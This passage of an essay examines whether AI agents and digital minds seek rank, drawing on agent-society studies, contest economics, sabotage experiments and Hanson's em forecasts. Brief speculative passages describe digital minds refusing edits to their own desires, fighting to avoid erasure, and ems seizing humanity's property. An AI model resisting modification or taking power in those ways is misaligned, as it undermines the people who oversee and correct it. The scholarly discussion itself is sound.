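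Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed seven million posts by 32,000 of the site's agents over a year. Agents tended to connect with others like themselves and to influence one another, as people do. Neither pattern requires a wish for rank. Agents gaining from abuse would be a more direct sign of dominance, but the study found little of that. Among 9,813 agents that had posted something toxic, 80% got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts than on their toxic ones. Abuse wasn't a good way to get attention, though the result can't show whether any agent was seeking it.

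### Winning by staying out

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete repeatedly for a resource that could serve only a few of them at once, such as a charging station with two sockets. Johnson compares the groups that formed to the tribes of boys in William Golding's *Lord of the Flies* and writes of "tribal dominance". This dramatic language makes the study sound like evidence of a struggle for dominance.

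The agents had far less information than the boys did. Each ran a tiny language model with between 124 million and 410 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Its only input was a list such as "3,1,2,4", which gave the number of agents that had tried to use the resource in each recent round. The model predicted the next number, and outside code turned the prediction into a probability of trying. Outside code also grouped the agents into tribes by how closely they followed their model's prediction. The models' input never mentioned the tribes, and their parameters never changed.

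Johnson found that when the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, the more sophisticated populations overloaded it more often than agents that tossed a weighted coin. When it could serve more than half, they overloaded it less often. Adding tribes reduced overload when the resource was scarce and increased overload when it was plentiful.

With room for only one agent, the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their model's prediction won 84.2% of the time. When too many agents tried to use the resource, those that held back scored +1 and those that tried scored −1. An agent could win by using the resource only in the 8.5% of rounds without an overload, so the followers must have won at least 75.7% of rounds by staying out when their models predicted a crowd. An observer who saw only the scores might mistake them for the dominant tribe, although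 they mostly went without the resource.

Model size doesn't matter much to this conclusion. Johnson cites related work in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same game and coordinated worse than the small models, which suggests that the overload isn't specific to small models. But the larger models were still guessing the size of a crowd rather than competing for rank.

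### Has any agent paid for rank?

Much of the research on societies of language-model agents can't test for a status motive, because the experimenters build attention to rank into the setup. For example, *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) prompts each agent to rate every action it sees for respect and for assertion of power, so the agents can hardly ignore status.

Looser definitions of power-seeking may include behaviour that has nothing to do with rank. *Human Values Matter* (2026) counts an agent as power-seeking if it acts mainly to gain control or resources beyond what it needs for short-term survival, such as by attacking others when it already has enough. It also counts flattery of powerful agents. But a surplus or a powerful friend can protect an agent later on, so both kinds of behaviour could come from a wish to survive for longer.

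In one simulation, agents spend money on status. *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (2026) gives agents human personas and simulates their daily lives, in which they buy food, gadgets, clothes and accessories. Agents became so excited about Labubu, a collectable toy, that they bought more as the price rose. When the researchers removed social life and kept everything else the same, the agents bought far fewer status goods, so the purchases depended on other agents. But the money was simulated, and a model that plays a fashionable young consumer well ought to buy fashionable things. The agents also went on simulated first dates, where each could see what the other owned, so a status good could bring an agent something besides rank.

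*neuralFOMO* (2025) comes closest to testing this. Eight language models each chose among four ways of dividing points between themselves and a peer. Each model chose first without information about the competition, again after being told it was ahead or behind, and a last time after seeing the peer's choice. In one version, the options that gave the model more points also gave it a smaller lead, so a model choosing only by relative payoff would give up points to get further ahead.

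Even if a model took the smaller sum, that would be only weak evidence of a status motive, because the model loses nothing of value by giving up points. A model told that it is behind may also take this as a hint that it is supposed to win. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) notes that language models' choices in games without real stakes depend on the prompt and are far more generous than people's. It also cites an audit in which most group effects reported in societies of language-model agents vanished or reversed once researchers added proper controls.

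In that study's basic set-up, eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups allocate points for ten rounds. When giving came at the giver's expense, the agents' history with one another began to matter, and its effect grew with the number of rounds before levelling off at a point that differed between models. The researchers also let agents display their group's badge after a member succeeded, or disown a disgraced member, in both cases at their own expense.

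Buying a badge looks more like seeking status than anything Barkett's senior agents did. But the badge advertises the group's success, not the agent's own rank, and other members may treat an agent better for wearing it. None of these studies shows an agent giving up something useful for rank that brought it no other benefit. To test for this, the experimenters could still require an agent to give something up for the badge, but make it something the agent needs for a task, such as computing time, and truthfully tell the agent that nobody who sees the badge will interact with that agent again.

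## When does competition for rank waste effort, and when does it produce something?

Agents that want rank will spend resources such as time, money or computing power to get it. The number of places is fixed, so whether the group gains or loses depends on what else the spending does. The group gains when programmers compete by fixing faults, and loses when guests compete by arriving in expensive cars. Economists have described both kinds of contest.

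### Why the effort can be wasted

Fred Hirsch introduced positional goods to economics in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. He compared competing for them to standing on tiptoe in a crowd. One person who does this sees better, but when everyone does it, their feet hurt and nobody sees any better than before.

Education can work the same way. Suppose an employer hires the best-qualified of five applicants, who all have a first degree. If only one of them spends a year on a master's degree, she gets the job. If all five do, their chances are the same as before and each has lost a year's pay. The year isn't wasted, though, if they learned something useful.

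Robert Frank argued in 1985 that people who compete over what others can see neglect what others can't, such as savings and free time. Suppose two engineers each lose 3 by working late, because they miss an evening at home. Each gains 5 from looking more committed than the other and loses 5 from looking less committed. If only one works late, she is 2 better off and her colleague is 5 worse off. If both do, neither looks more committed and each is 3 worse off. Neither does better by going home alone, since she would then lose 5 instead of 3.

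In 2004 Ed Hopkins and Tatiana Kornienko modelled a society in which people care about their rank in spending on one visible good. Richer people spend more on it, so the ranking follows income, as it would if nobody had tried to climb. But everyone spends more on the good than they would like, because anyone who cut back would fall behind people with slightly less money. If others get richer, the pressure to spend grows, and a person whose income hasn't changed is worse off.

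Their model also implies that the poor can lose when incomes become more equal. If three neighbours earn 20, 30 and 40, the poorest can't easily outspend the others and has little reason to try. If they earn 28, 30 and 32, a little more visible spending could move any of them up a place, so all feel more pressure to spend. This result depends on two assumptions, that people care about rank in a single good and that the spending benefits no one else.

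### Why it can be useful

Employers often use rank as a prize to get people to work. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen analysed such tournaments in 1981. Suppose two salespeople compete for a bonus of 500, and luck also affects their sales. If an extra hour of work raises a salesperson's chance of winning by 2 percentage points, the hour is worth 10 to her. If it also earns the firm 10, she has the right incentive. If luck matters more and the hour adds only 1 point to her chance, the firm needs a bonus of 1,000 to give her the same incentive.

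Lazear and Rosen showed that when workers don't mind risk, a well-chosen bonus for ranking higher can draw out the same effort as paying for each unit of output. The employer only has to know who did better, which is often easier to tell than how much each worker produced. Ranking also cancels out luck that the workers share, such as a bad year for the whole industry.

An employer can adjust a bonus that draws out too much effort or too little. When people want rank for itself, nobody sets the size of the prize. The employer gets the extra effort for free but has less control over its amount or form.

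Roger Congleton pointed out in 1989 that status contests affect bystanders differently. Rich families who compete to give the most to a hospital help its patients, while men who duel over their honour leave widows. Bystanders have a reason to admire the donors and discourage the duellists, so he thought that contests with useful side effects would tend to replace harmful ones.

Whether competition for rank wastes effort or produces something depends on whose admiration the contestants want. Gang members who compete in violence want the respect of other members, and their neighbours' disapproval may not bother them.

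### How much effort a contest uses up

A simple model, which economists call a Tullock contest after Gordon Tullock, gives a rough measure of the waste. Suppose n equal rivals compete for first place, which is worth V to each of them. Each rival's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, as if effort bought raffle tickets. A rival that spends x while the others together spend Y can expect to gain:

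Vx/(x + Y) − x

It should keep spending until one more unit of effort adds exactly one unit to the prize it can expect, which happens when:

VY/(x + Y)² = 1

Equal rivals all put in the same effort x, so the combined effort of any one rival's opponents is Y = (n − 1)x. Substituting this gives an effort of (n − 1)V/n² for each rival and (n − 1)V/n in total.

If the prize is worth 100, two rivals each put in effort worth 25, or 50 in total. Ten rivals put in only 9 each, but 90 in total. Each of the ten has a 10% chance of winning, so its expected net gain is just 1. As more rivals enter, which would be easy if AIs could copy themselves, total effort approaches the full value of the prize.

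Now suppose each unit of effort also brings other people a benefit b. The group, including those people, ends up with:

V + (b − 1) × total effort

A lottery could award first place with no effort and leave the group with V, so rivalry does better only if b is greater than 1.

| Benefit to others per unit of effort | Group total with a lottery | With two rivals | With ten rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
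| 0 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 150 | 190 |

Adding rivals increases total effort, which leaves the group better off only if the extra effort produces more than it uses up. The benefit of each extra unit usually falls as effort grows, because the programmers find the worst faults early. If the first 50 units are worth 2 each to others and the rest only 0.5, the group ends up with 150 with two rivals and 130 with ten, because the eight extra rivals add 40 units of effort that produce a benefit of only 20.

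The formula also counts first place as a gain of 100 for the group. If the losers together mind losing as much as the winner enjoys winning, first place adds nothing overall, and every figure in the table falls by 100. Rivalry still beats a lottery only if b is greater than 1, because a lottery would have losers too.

Rivals compete less hard when one of them cares less about winning. If first place is worth 100 to one rival and 50 to the other, they spend about 22 and 11, for a total of 33 instead of the 50 they would spend if it were worth 100 to both.

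### What sabotage changes

So far, a rival could improve its chances only by working harder. Suppose it could also spend one unit of effort to destroy three units of a competitor's work. The table shows how much one extra unit of effort raises a rival's expected prize if the others don't react.

| Number of rivals | One more unit of work | One unit of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 3.19 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.34 |

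Sabotage returns over three times as much as work when there are two rivals, but with ten it returns less than the 1 unit it uses up, because the other eight also benefit from the victim's loss. Selection by relative payoff favours harmful acts in small groups for much the same reason.

Sabotage also raises the benefit per unit of work, b, that makes a contest worth holding. Suppose b is 2 and two rivals spend 50 units between them. Without sabotage, the group ends up with 100 + 100 − 50 = 150. If the rivals instead spend 10 of those units on sabotage and destroy 30 of the 40 units of work, the remaining 10 bring others a benefit of 20. The group then has 100 + 20 − 50 = 70, less than the 100 it would have after a lottery. This contest would beat a lottery only if b were greater than 5, whereas without sabotage b would only need to be greater than 1.

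This assumes that the rivals still spend 50 units in total. They might fight harder once sabotage begins, or they might give up.

### Paying to move up a ranking

Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, tested what people do when they can work, cheat or sabotage others for a rank that earns them no money. They recruited 585 students in France and put them in groups of three that changed after each of ten rounds. In every round, each student received a flat wage of 10 tokens, worth one euro, and had two minutes to decode numbers into letters. The task was deliberately dull, and students could read magazines instead.

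Some students learned only their own score, and others also saw their rank in their group. In a third version, students who had seen their rank could then buy up to 20 points of fake output for themselves. In a fourth, they could pay to anonymously take up to 20 points off each of the other two group members. Each point cost half a token. The table gives the average scores in the versions without medals.

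| Version | Score from the student's own work | Final score | Share of rounds with no work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 23.15 | 23.15 | 7.77% |
| Ranking | 28.84 | 28.84 | 0.60% |
| Ranking with fake output | 28.14 | 28.99 | 6.17% |
| Ranking with sabotage | 25.51 | 25.09 | 8.19% |

In an experiment by Charness and colleagues, ranking alone raised students' output by about 25%, although they earned nothing by it. When sabotage was possible, the average final score was 3.75 points lower than with ranking alone. Only 0.42 of those points came from destroyed work, and the other 3.33 came from students doing less work. Students who never sabotaged anyone did less, even in rounds when nobody had sabotaged them. The researchers think the hostile setting discouraged them.

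The average final score was about two points higher with ranking than without it, so roughly a third of the gain from ranking remained after sabotage, although the paper states that sabotage offset the gain completely.

In any one round, about 7% of the students who could sabotage others did so, and they spent about a fifth of the round's wage on it. About 15% of those who could buy fake output did. Over all ten rounds, 35% of students in each version paid at least once.

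These payments pass the test for a status motive, since students gave up money for a rank that brought them none. The motive may have involved reputation, because students could see how often their new partners had come first and last in earlier rounds. Some sabotage was also revenge, since students who had just lost points to sabotage were more likely to sabotage somebody. But revenge doesn't explain why students mostly attacked whoever ranked just above them or had tied with them.

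In another variant, the best performer in each group saw a gold medal on the screen and the worst saw a donkey hat. Average sabotage rose from 0.41 points per round to 1.07, and the share of students who sabotaged at least once rose from 35% to 51%. The symbols didn't make students work harder, and effort fell slightly among students who could only see their rank.

Students also used less sabotage but bought more fake output when competing against people from their own school. Shared identity seems to have made them more competitive while discouraging direct harm.

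Nobody had a use for the decoded letters, so b was zero in this experiment and even the honest extra effort was waste. In a real job, a 25% rise in output might be worth a lot. Charness and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which feedback about rank made salespeople work less, possibly because some learned they ranked lower than they had expected.

Saboteurs in a real office would risk being caught, which might deter them. But victims who found out who had attacked them might retaliate. The experiment didn't test this.

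### Rivals with a shared history

The students in this experiment were strangers, but people often compete against someone they know. In *Whatever It Takes to Win*, Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues (2016) define rivalry as a relationship that makes winning matter more than the prize alone would. It tends to develop between similar people who have competed often and closely. A tennis player may care intensely about beating an old rival in a charity match, even though neither has anything to gain.

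In the contest model, rivalry raises V, the value of winning. If two people value winning at 100, each puts in effort worth 25. If their history raises V to 150, each puts in 37.5. The model doesn't determine whether the extra effort goes into training or cheating.

Runners competing for rank mostly have to put their effort into running. *The Upside of Rivalry*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which Gavin Kilduff analysed six years of results from an amateur running club, covering 82 runners and 112 races. He identified likely rivals by how similar they were in age and sex, how often they had raced each other and how close those races were. People ran about 4.92 seconds per kilometre faster when a rival was in the race, or about 25 seconds over five kilometres.

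The psychologist Thomas Britt says in Science News' *To do your best, find a rival* that the link between racing a rival and running faster doesn't quite prove that the rival makes the runner go faster. Runners choose their races, so two rivals may both turn up on days when they are fit, or both prefer a fast course.

Rivalry may also motivate people when the rival isn't there. *The Long Shadow of Rivalry* examined American college basketball and four professional leagues. Teams did better in the post-season tournament the year after a rival had done well, especially if the rival had won. However, only one team can win a tournament, so when one team does better, another does worse. Society gains only if the games are better to watch or the players benefit from their training in some lasting way.

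Footballers can also foul one another. Kilduff and colleagues examined 2,788 matches in Serie A, Italy's top league, between 2002 and 2009, and treated teams from the same city as rivals. Referees gave an average of 6.03 yellow cards in matches between rivals and 4.25 in other matches. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for attendance, the closeness of the match, the teams' league positions and how often each referee gave cards. Referees might still be stricter in matches they expect to be rough, and players sometimes get yellow cards for harmless acts such as taking off a shirt to celebrate.

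An experiment with 70 students at Ohio State University avoided the problem of referees. Each student believed their partner attended either the University of Michigan, Ohio State's great rival, or one of two other universities. The partner was to choose between two options, one paying the student 80 cents and the partner 40, and the other paying the reverse. Only the student knew which option was which, and could tell the partner the truth or lie.

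After the researchers excluded five suspicious participants, 12 of the 24 people facing the rival university (50%) had lied, compared with 5 of the 41 others (12.2%). The difference remained when the researchers took into account how much participants disliked the other university, though the groups were small. The lie produced nothing, since the two payments added up to $1.20 whichever option the partner chose.

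In another experiment, 101 adults played car dealers selling a piece of equipment. They had a real offer of $25,000 from somebody else and could exaggerate it to get a better price. Some read that the buyer was an old rival, and 56.4% of them misled the buyer, compared with 32.7% of those who read that they and the buyer had little history. Lies about the exact figure were about equally common in both groups. The difference came from vaguer deception, such as hinting at several offers. But the first group read in their instructions that they felt "a good deal of rivalry", which may have suggested how they ought to behave.

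Rivalry can also lead people to take more risks. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) reports this effect in both archival data and a laboratory experiment. Extra risk may help a competitor who is trailing, but the group may be worse off if a failure harms many agents.

### An award with no visible losers

Recognition can motivate people even if they don't compete for it. Gallus (2017, *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*) created an award for new volunteers on the German-language Wikipedia, which was struggling to keep them. Each month for 11 months, she screened out vandals and advertisers, then gave the award to 150 of the remaining newcomers, chosen at random from about 370. Recipients of the "Edelweiss with Star" got a picture and a message on their discussion page, and their pseudonyms appeared on a public list. The award came with no money and was unlikely to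 help anyone's career, since most people edit under pseudonyms.

In the following month, 42% of the 1,617 recipients of the award were still active, compared with 35% of the 2,390 editors who had not received it. Recipients were also more likely to edit articles (36% compared with 32%) and to join discussions with other editors (19% compared with 13%). The difference in general activity remained statistically significant for a year, but it shrank to three percentage points by the end, and some recipients had received further awards in the meantime.

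Because Gallus assigned the award at random, it very probably caused the difference. It's less clear that status was the reason. Only 94 recipients, or 5.8%, displayed the award on their personal page, though others may have thought it would look boastful. Several wrote to say how happy they were that somebody had noticed their work. That fits a wish for other people's good opinion, such as Byrnes's Approval Reward, at least as well as a wish to outrank others. The award may also have made newcomers feel they belonged.

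The experiment doesn't show how a contest for the award would have turned out, because newcomers didn't work towards the award and those who missed out most likely never knew it existed. Gallus didn't assign the two higher awards at random because people who had tried for them and failed might have been discouraged. She also warns that an award loses its value if organisers give it too often. An open contest for the same award might have motivated more people, but it might also have disappointed more people once the winners were announced.

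### What earns rank

These studies suggest that people will work for rank, and that some will also lie, cheat or do harm to get it. A group therefore benefits most when the easiest way to gain rank is to do something useful. This is more likely in contests for prestige than in contests for dominance.

But the people who confer rank must be able to judge who has helped them. Patients can judge a surgeon's confidence more easily than her skill, so a contest for their admiration may reward confidence. Visible scores can also mislead. When the students bought fake output, their real work hardly suffered, but the ranking became a worse guide to who had done it. If AI agents earned rank by the number of faults they reported, they might report trivial ones or introduce faults to find later.

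The people who benefit from the work also need some say in the ranking. Wikipedia's readers gain from good articles, and the editors who set up the award cared about those readers. If only agents decided one another's rank, they might reward whatever impressed them, even if it helped no one else.

### How easily rivals can hurt one another

An agent can harm a rival if it has access to the rival's work or can spread false reports about the rival. Separating the agents' work makes this harder, just as lanes make it harder for swimmers to obstruct one another. But separation can also remove some of the benefits of shared access. For example, programmers who can't change one another's code can't fix its bugs.

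Detection is another option, but it has to be reliable enough for agents to trust. In the decoding-task experiment, most of the damage came from people working less once sabotage was possible. Catching some saboteurs afterwards might do little to reassure the others.

### How many ladders there are

People can often choose among several rankings, or ladders. The experiments here didn't vary the number of ladders, so its effect can only be estimated from the model. There, ten agents competing for a single first place worth 100 spend 90 in total. If they split into five pairs, each competing for its own first place worth 20, each pair spends 10 and the total falls to 50.

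| Benefit to others per unit of effort | Group total with one ladder of ten | With five ladders of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 75 |
| 2 | 190 | 150 |

More ladders therefore reduce the waste when the effort is of little use, but they also reduce the output when it is useful.

The result depends on how much first place on a smaller ladder is worth. If the best singer and the best chess player each value their position as much as being first overall, all five prizes are worth 100. The ten agents then put in more effort, 250 in total, but the prizes are worth 500, so each agent can expect a net gain of 25 instead of 1.

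Frank described a related benefit of having many groups to choose from. Someone who cares a lot about rank can take a lower-paid job where she will be the best, and colleagues who care less about rank can take higher pay in return for ranking below her.

Small ladders also give agents more reason to sabotage each other. When two agents compete for a prize of 20, each puts in 5 units of effort. With 1 more unit, an agent could destroy three units of the other's work and raise its expected prize by about 4.3. If all ten agents competed on all five ladders, sabotage would no longer be worthwhile, but total effort would rise to 90 again. So the best number of ladders depends on whether the work is useful and whether agents can damage it.

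## What would copying, editing and speed change about rank among digital minds?

A digital mind is any mind that runs on a computer, whether it emulates a particular person or was designed from scratch. Such a mind might be able to copy itself, run faster than others or change its own wants, which no person or baboon competing for rank has been able to do. Nobody has observed a society of digital minds, so everything written about one is a forecast.

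### What the forecasts claim about status

The most detailed forecast is Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which assumes that emulations, or "ems", become cheap while other kinds of AI are still less than halfway to human ability. Events since 2016 have gone the other way, as language models already do skilled work and a human emulation may be decades off. Hanson's reasoning about copying and speed could still apply to other digital minds, but his reasoning from human nature applies only to minds that resemble people.

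Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects about 1,000 clans to earn most of the wages. He expects faster ems to have higher status, because they tend to be bosses, embody more wealth and hear news first. He also thinks ems will cluster at a few speeds, each about eight times the one below, which would create a class system. Humans and retired ems, who run slowly, would rank low.

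In *What Status Ems?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson lists 21 things that ems (brain emulations) might count towards status, including wealth, wages and number of copies. He says it is unclear which would matter most, because we lack a good theory of status.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that competition could favour minds that do nothing but work, so that play, art and humour die out. These might survive because people use them partly to show off qualities that are hard to fake. Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this, because future minds may find more efficient ways to prove their qualities.

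*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) usually uses "status" to mean moral status, or how much a being's interests count. Only one sentence concerns social rank. It calls pleasure from relative status or power over others "structurally scarce", which is one of several reasons given for why evolved minds get so little pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that designers could loosen these limits in digital minds.

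None of these works calculates how copying or exact measurement would affect a contest for rank. Simple models can suggest an answer, but their numbers are only illustrative.

### Copies as extra entries

Suppose ten equal agents enter a contest that luck decides, so each has a 10% chance of first place. One agent then enters nine copies of itself as well. The agent and its copies now hold ten of the 19 entries, so the chance that one of them wins is 53%. If the agent regards a copy's win as its own, copying has helped it a lot. If it wants to be first itself, its chance has fallen to 1 in 19, because it has added nine equal rivals.

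Hanson expects ems to take the first view. He thinks they will trust their clans more than we trust our families, and that clans will discourage members from competing with one another. In *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), he predicts that clans will show off their shared abilities, while individual ems try to show that they are good team players.

Human rivalries tend to develop between similar people who compete often and closely. This gives some reason to expect rivalry between copies of the same em (brain emulation), since an em is most similar to its own copies. Hanson's ems would avoid some of this friction by having only one member of each clan of copies in any social setting.

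If copies do share the credit, every agent has a reason to make them. Suppose first place is worth 100 to each agent and its copies, and each entry costs 1. The contest formula from the previous section applies, with entries in place of effort. Each of the ten agents ends up with nine entries, so the entries cost 90 in total, out of the 100 that first place is worth, and each agent still has a 10% chance of winning.

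That may be worthwhile if the entries are useful. If each entry is a vaccine design whose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the best of ten designs averages about 91 and the best of 90 about 99. That improvement might justify 80 more entries for a vaccine, but probably not for a birthday poem. Copying therefore tends to create waste unless the extra entries produce something that others can use.

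An agent that wants prestige could also make a thousand copies of itself and have them all praise it. Shulman and Bostrom consider a similar problem in elections, where people might create "voting-clones", and suggest that the creator could have to share its voting power with them. Under the same rule for praise, the approval of a thousand copies would count as one agent's. The rule would not help against dominance, because the copies could still threaten others however their approval was counted. Small human groups can restrain a bully by joining forces, but a bully that copies itself might outnumber its opponents.

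Copying also increases the number of losers. A contest with ten entries leaves nine minds that didn't come first, and one with 90 entries leaves 89. If each loser suffers equally, the larger contest causes about ten times as much suffering. The winner's copies have less reason to mind losing if they share the credit.

A digital mind that loses a contest may also be erased. Shulman and Bostrom warn that economic pressure could lead to the frequent erasure of "obsolete" minds to make room for more productive ones on the same hardware. A mind that expects erasure if it gives way has little to lose by fighting, so even a very weak one might fight. Hanson thinks ems would take this more calmly, because they would see a copy that ends after a short task as a part of themselves they choose not to remember. If he is right, erasing such copies would not make contests much fiercer, but copies facing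 erasure might not agree with him.

### Racing to be faster

Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. A mind that runs eight times as fast then pays about eight times as much for hardware each day but does eight times as much thinking, so each thought costs about the same and speed isn't wasteful in itself.

Extra speed is wasteful when minds buy it only to get ahead. Suppose two traders compete to react first to the news. If one runs eight times as fast, it always wins, so the other has a reason to speed up too. Once both run eight times as fast, neither has an advantage and each pays eight times as much. The traders gain only if they have useful work for the extra thinking. Hanson lists "overly fast ems" among the likely market failures of the future economy he describes, and a race for rank could be one cause.

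A fast mind also has more time in which to suffer. Hanson's typical working em runs about 1,000 times as fast as a person, so a three-day dispute would feel to it like about eight years. Shulman and Bostrom argue that subjective time is the right measure for benefits such as a longer life. If the same is true of suffering, a calendar year at the lowest rank would be far worse for a fast mind than for a slow one. The slowest minds might rank lowest and also have the least subjective time in which to suffer from it.

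People would also have little time to step in. A century of subjective time passes for such an em in about five weeks, so a ranking could form, turn violent and collapse within weeks. In a critique of Hanson's book on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan makes a similar calculation about the risk of ems seizing humanity's property. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of doing so, he calculates, the chance over one human year would be around 40%.

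### When everyone can see the scores

Digital minds might be able to test one another's abilities much more precisely than people can. For example, operators could run a copy of a mind on a thousand standard problems and publish the results.

Exact scores of ability would prevent some fights. Suppose a hen competing with a stronger one for a worm believes she has a 40% chance of winning when it is really 20%. She would fight when she should walk away, and an accurate score would correct her. But scores wouldn't prevent a fight between equals, since both have reason to try. Newly made copies are exactly equal, so they would need a convention, such as letting the older copy go first.

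Scores should also reduce showing off, since a client who can read a lawyer's test results has less reason to be impressed by an expensive office. Hanson expects ems to show off less than we do, partly because they will know one another better and partly because they will be poorer. Ems might still show off qualities that are harder to test, such as loyalty.

However, exact scores could also make small differences matter more. Hickey and Davidsen (2017), in *Self-organization and time-stability of social hierarchies*, simulated a society in which individuals meet in pairs and the winner takes a fixed fraction of the loser's status. If S₁ is the higher status and S₂ the lower, the chance that the higher-ranked individual wins is:

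p = 1/(1 + (S₂/S₁)^α)

The number α sets how much a lead in status counts. The table shows what happens when the leader has a status of 2, its rival has 1, and the loser gives up 10% of its status.

| α | Chance that the leader wins | Average change in the leader's status |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.05 |
| 1 | 67% | 0 |
| 3 | 89% | +0.07 |

When α is above 1, the leader tends to pull further ahead. Depending on α and the fraction at stake, the simulated societies either settled into a spread of ranks or ended with one individual holding nearly all the status. Some societies heading for the second outcome stayed in between for so long that they looked stable.

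Exact scores would act like a higher α if they let everyone see who is slightly ahead and the others defer to that individual. This is an inference, and it applies only to things a loser can lose, such as attention or computing time, and not to skill at chess, which a mind keeps after losing a match.

Measurement tends to reduce open conflict, but it may leave low-ranking minds with less hope. A mind with a precise score can't blame its low rank on luck or on others' misjudgment as easily as a person can.

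Association for Psychological Science's *In Sickness or in Wealth* describes a survey of almost 7,000 British civil servants, in which those who placed themselves low on a ten-step social ladder had more depression, angina and diabetes. Illness may have made some of them rate themselves lower, so the survey doesn't show that low rank made them ill. UCSF (2000) reports that in stable groups of primates, subordinates have higher blood pressure and more of the stress hormone cortisol than dominant animals. An emulation couldn't develop angina because it has no heart, but it might become depressed if it reproduced the brain's response to stress.

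### A trillion minds on one ladder

Hanson's rough extrapolation from past eras suggests that ems would live in groups of about a trillion. If everyone in such a group were ranked on a single scale, a mind that outranked 99.9% of the others would still have about a billion above it.

Whether a digital mind would be bothered by living in a huge population depends on how it compares itself with others. A mind that compares itself with the average is no worse off in a group of a trillion than in a group of ten, so size alone need not make competition harsher. But a mind that wants to be the best, or to be known to everyone, would have almost no chance in the larger group and would be disappointed.

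According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that self-esteem is necessarily comparative, so one person can gain it only if another loses out. His answer was for people to have a variety of ways to compare themselves. A chapter on envy hosted by Econlib explains that someone hurt by a low score in one respect, such as making money, can look for another in which he does better. If a government made all incomes equal, people would compare themselves on the remaining differences and would have fewer to choose from.

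Suppose a large population divides into ladders of 100 members each, and a mind's rank on one ladder doesn't affect its rank on another. The table shows how likely an average mind is to rank first on at least one.

| Ladders each mind belongs to | Chance of first place on at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |

Most minds would be less likely to rank first at anything if the same ability helped in every ranking, because the same few minds would keep winning. First place also has to matter to the winner. Being the best of 100 at sorting invoices may not comfort a mind that wanted to be a composer.

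Copying could undermine Nozick's remedy. If most ems come from 1,000 people, as Hanson expects, millions of ems will have the same talents, and none of them can stand out by talent alone. They could still differ in experience and friendships. Hanson thinks most ems will take their clan for granted and build their identity around their job, team and associates, which would give them smaller groups to matter in.

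Economic competition could also push all digital minds into a single ranking. If operators judge every mind by its earnings per unit of hardware, a mind that is the best singer in its choir may still lose its place on the computer. Hanson expects a more competitive economy, with less variety in products and less spending on things that express people's identities.

How a population divides also affects rank. When Hickey and Davidsen mostly limited contests to individuals of similar status, a distinct upper class appeared. Separating minds by speed, as Hanson expects cities to do, might similarly place one class above another. Separate rankings for singing and chess would not create such classes, as long as nobody cared much which skill ranked higher.

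In a passage that Caplan quotes, Hanson argues that poverty will hurt ems less than it hurts poor people in rich societies, because most ems will be poor. This makes sense if the pain of poverty comes from having less than one's neighbours. But Hanson also expects ems to rank one another by speed, so an em could be as rich as its neighbours and still feel inferior to its faster boss.

### Which versions would spread

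One commenter on Overcoming Bias saw sound strategic reasons for ems (brain emulations) to have status contests. Another replied that if ems could edit their own desires, most might still remove the desire for at least some kinds of status, because it makes them unhappy overall.

An agent judges a proposed edit by what it wants now. If it badly wants to be first, it has a reason to refuse an edit that would make it stop trying, much as an ambitious politician might refuse a pill that made her content to lose. It might accept the edit if it also wanted to be happy, or if its rivals agreed to the same edit. Such an agreement would be easier to enforce if the rivals could inspect one another's minds.

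Hanson doubts that anyone will be able to change ems very much. He expects a limited set of useful tweaks, and thinks the features that last longest are those that support social interaction, embody shared standards and are common to most mammals. He doesn't apply this to the status motive in particular, but the motive seems at least to support social interaction.

Even if minds rarely edited themselves, competition would determine which versions became common. Caplan argues that employers would mostly copy "humble workaholics", selecting heavily for docility. Hanson expects successful ems to behave more like people who gain and keep power today, by promoting themselves more, flattering their bosses and asking directly for what they want. Both could be right, because an em can be docile towards its employer and still compete with its colleagues for the employer's favour.

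A simple model shows how the result could depend on what operators copy. Suppose a mind indifferent to status produces 100 units of work, while a status-seeking mind works harder and produces 110 but loses 0.2 units to quarrels for every 1% of the population that also seeks status.

| Share of status-seekers | Output of each status-seeker | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 110 | 100 |
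| 25% | 105 | 101.25 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 100% | 90 | 90 |

If operators copy the most productive individuals, status-seekers spread until they make up half the population, at which point their quarrels cancel the benefit of their extra work. If operators copy whole teams, as Hanson expects, teams in which about a quarter of the members are status-seekers produce the most and spread. But if high rank itself earns a mind more copies, status-seekers could take over completely, and everyone would then produce less than if no one cared about rank.

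Whoever chooses the edits determines what low rank feels like. A mind might edit itself to stop suffering from being last, and would then lose little by staying there. An operator might instead strengthen a worker's dread of low rank to make it work harder. Hanson argues that employers rarely use physical pain today because it doesn't motivate workers well in advanced industrial jobs. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if employers hurt them, and that regimes whose workers couldn't quit, such as Stalin's, used fear freely. A digital mind that couldn't leave would be in the same position as those regimes' workers, and its operator would need no threat beyond a lower rank.

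## Can designers keep the useful part of the status motive and leave out the rest?

The designer of a mind built from scratch can choose its innate drives. They might try to keep the wish to be admired for good work and leave out the pleasure of watching a rival fail. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) examines whether something like this could work.

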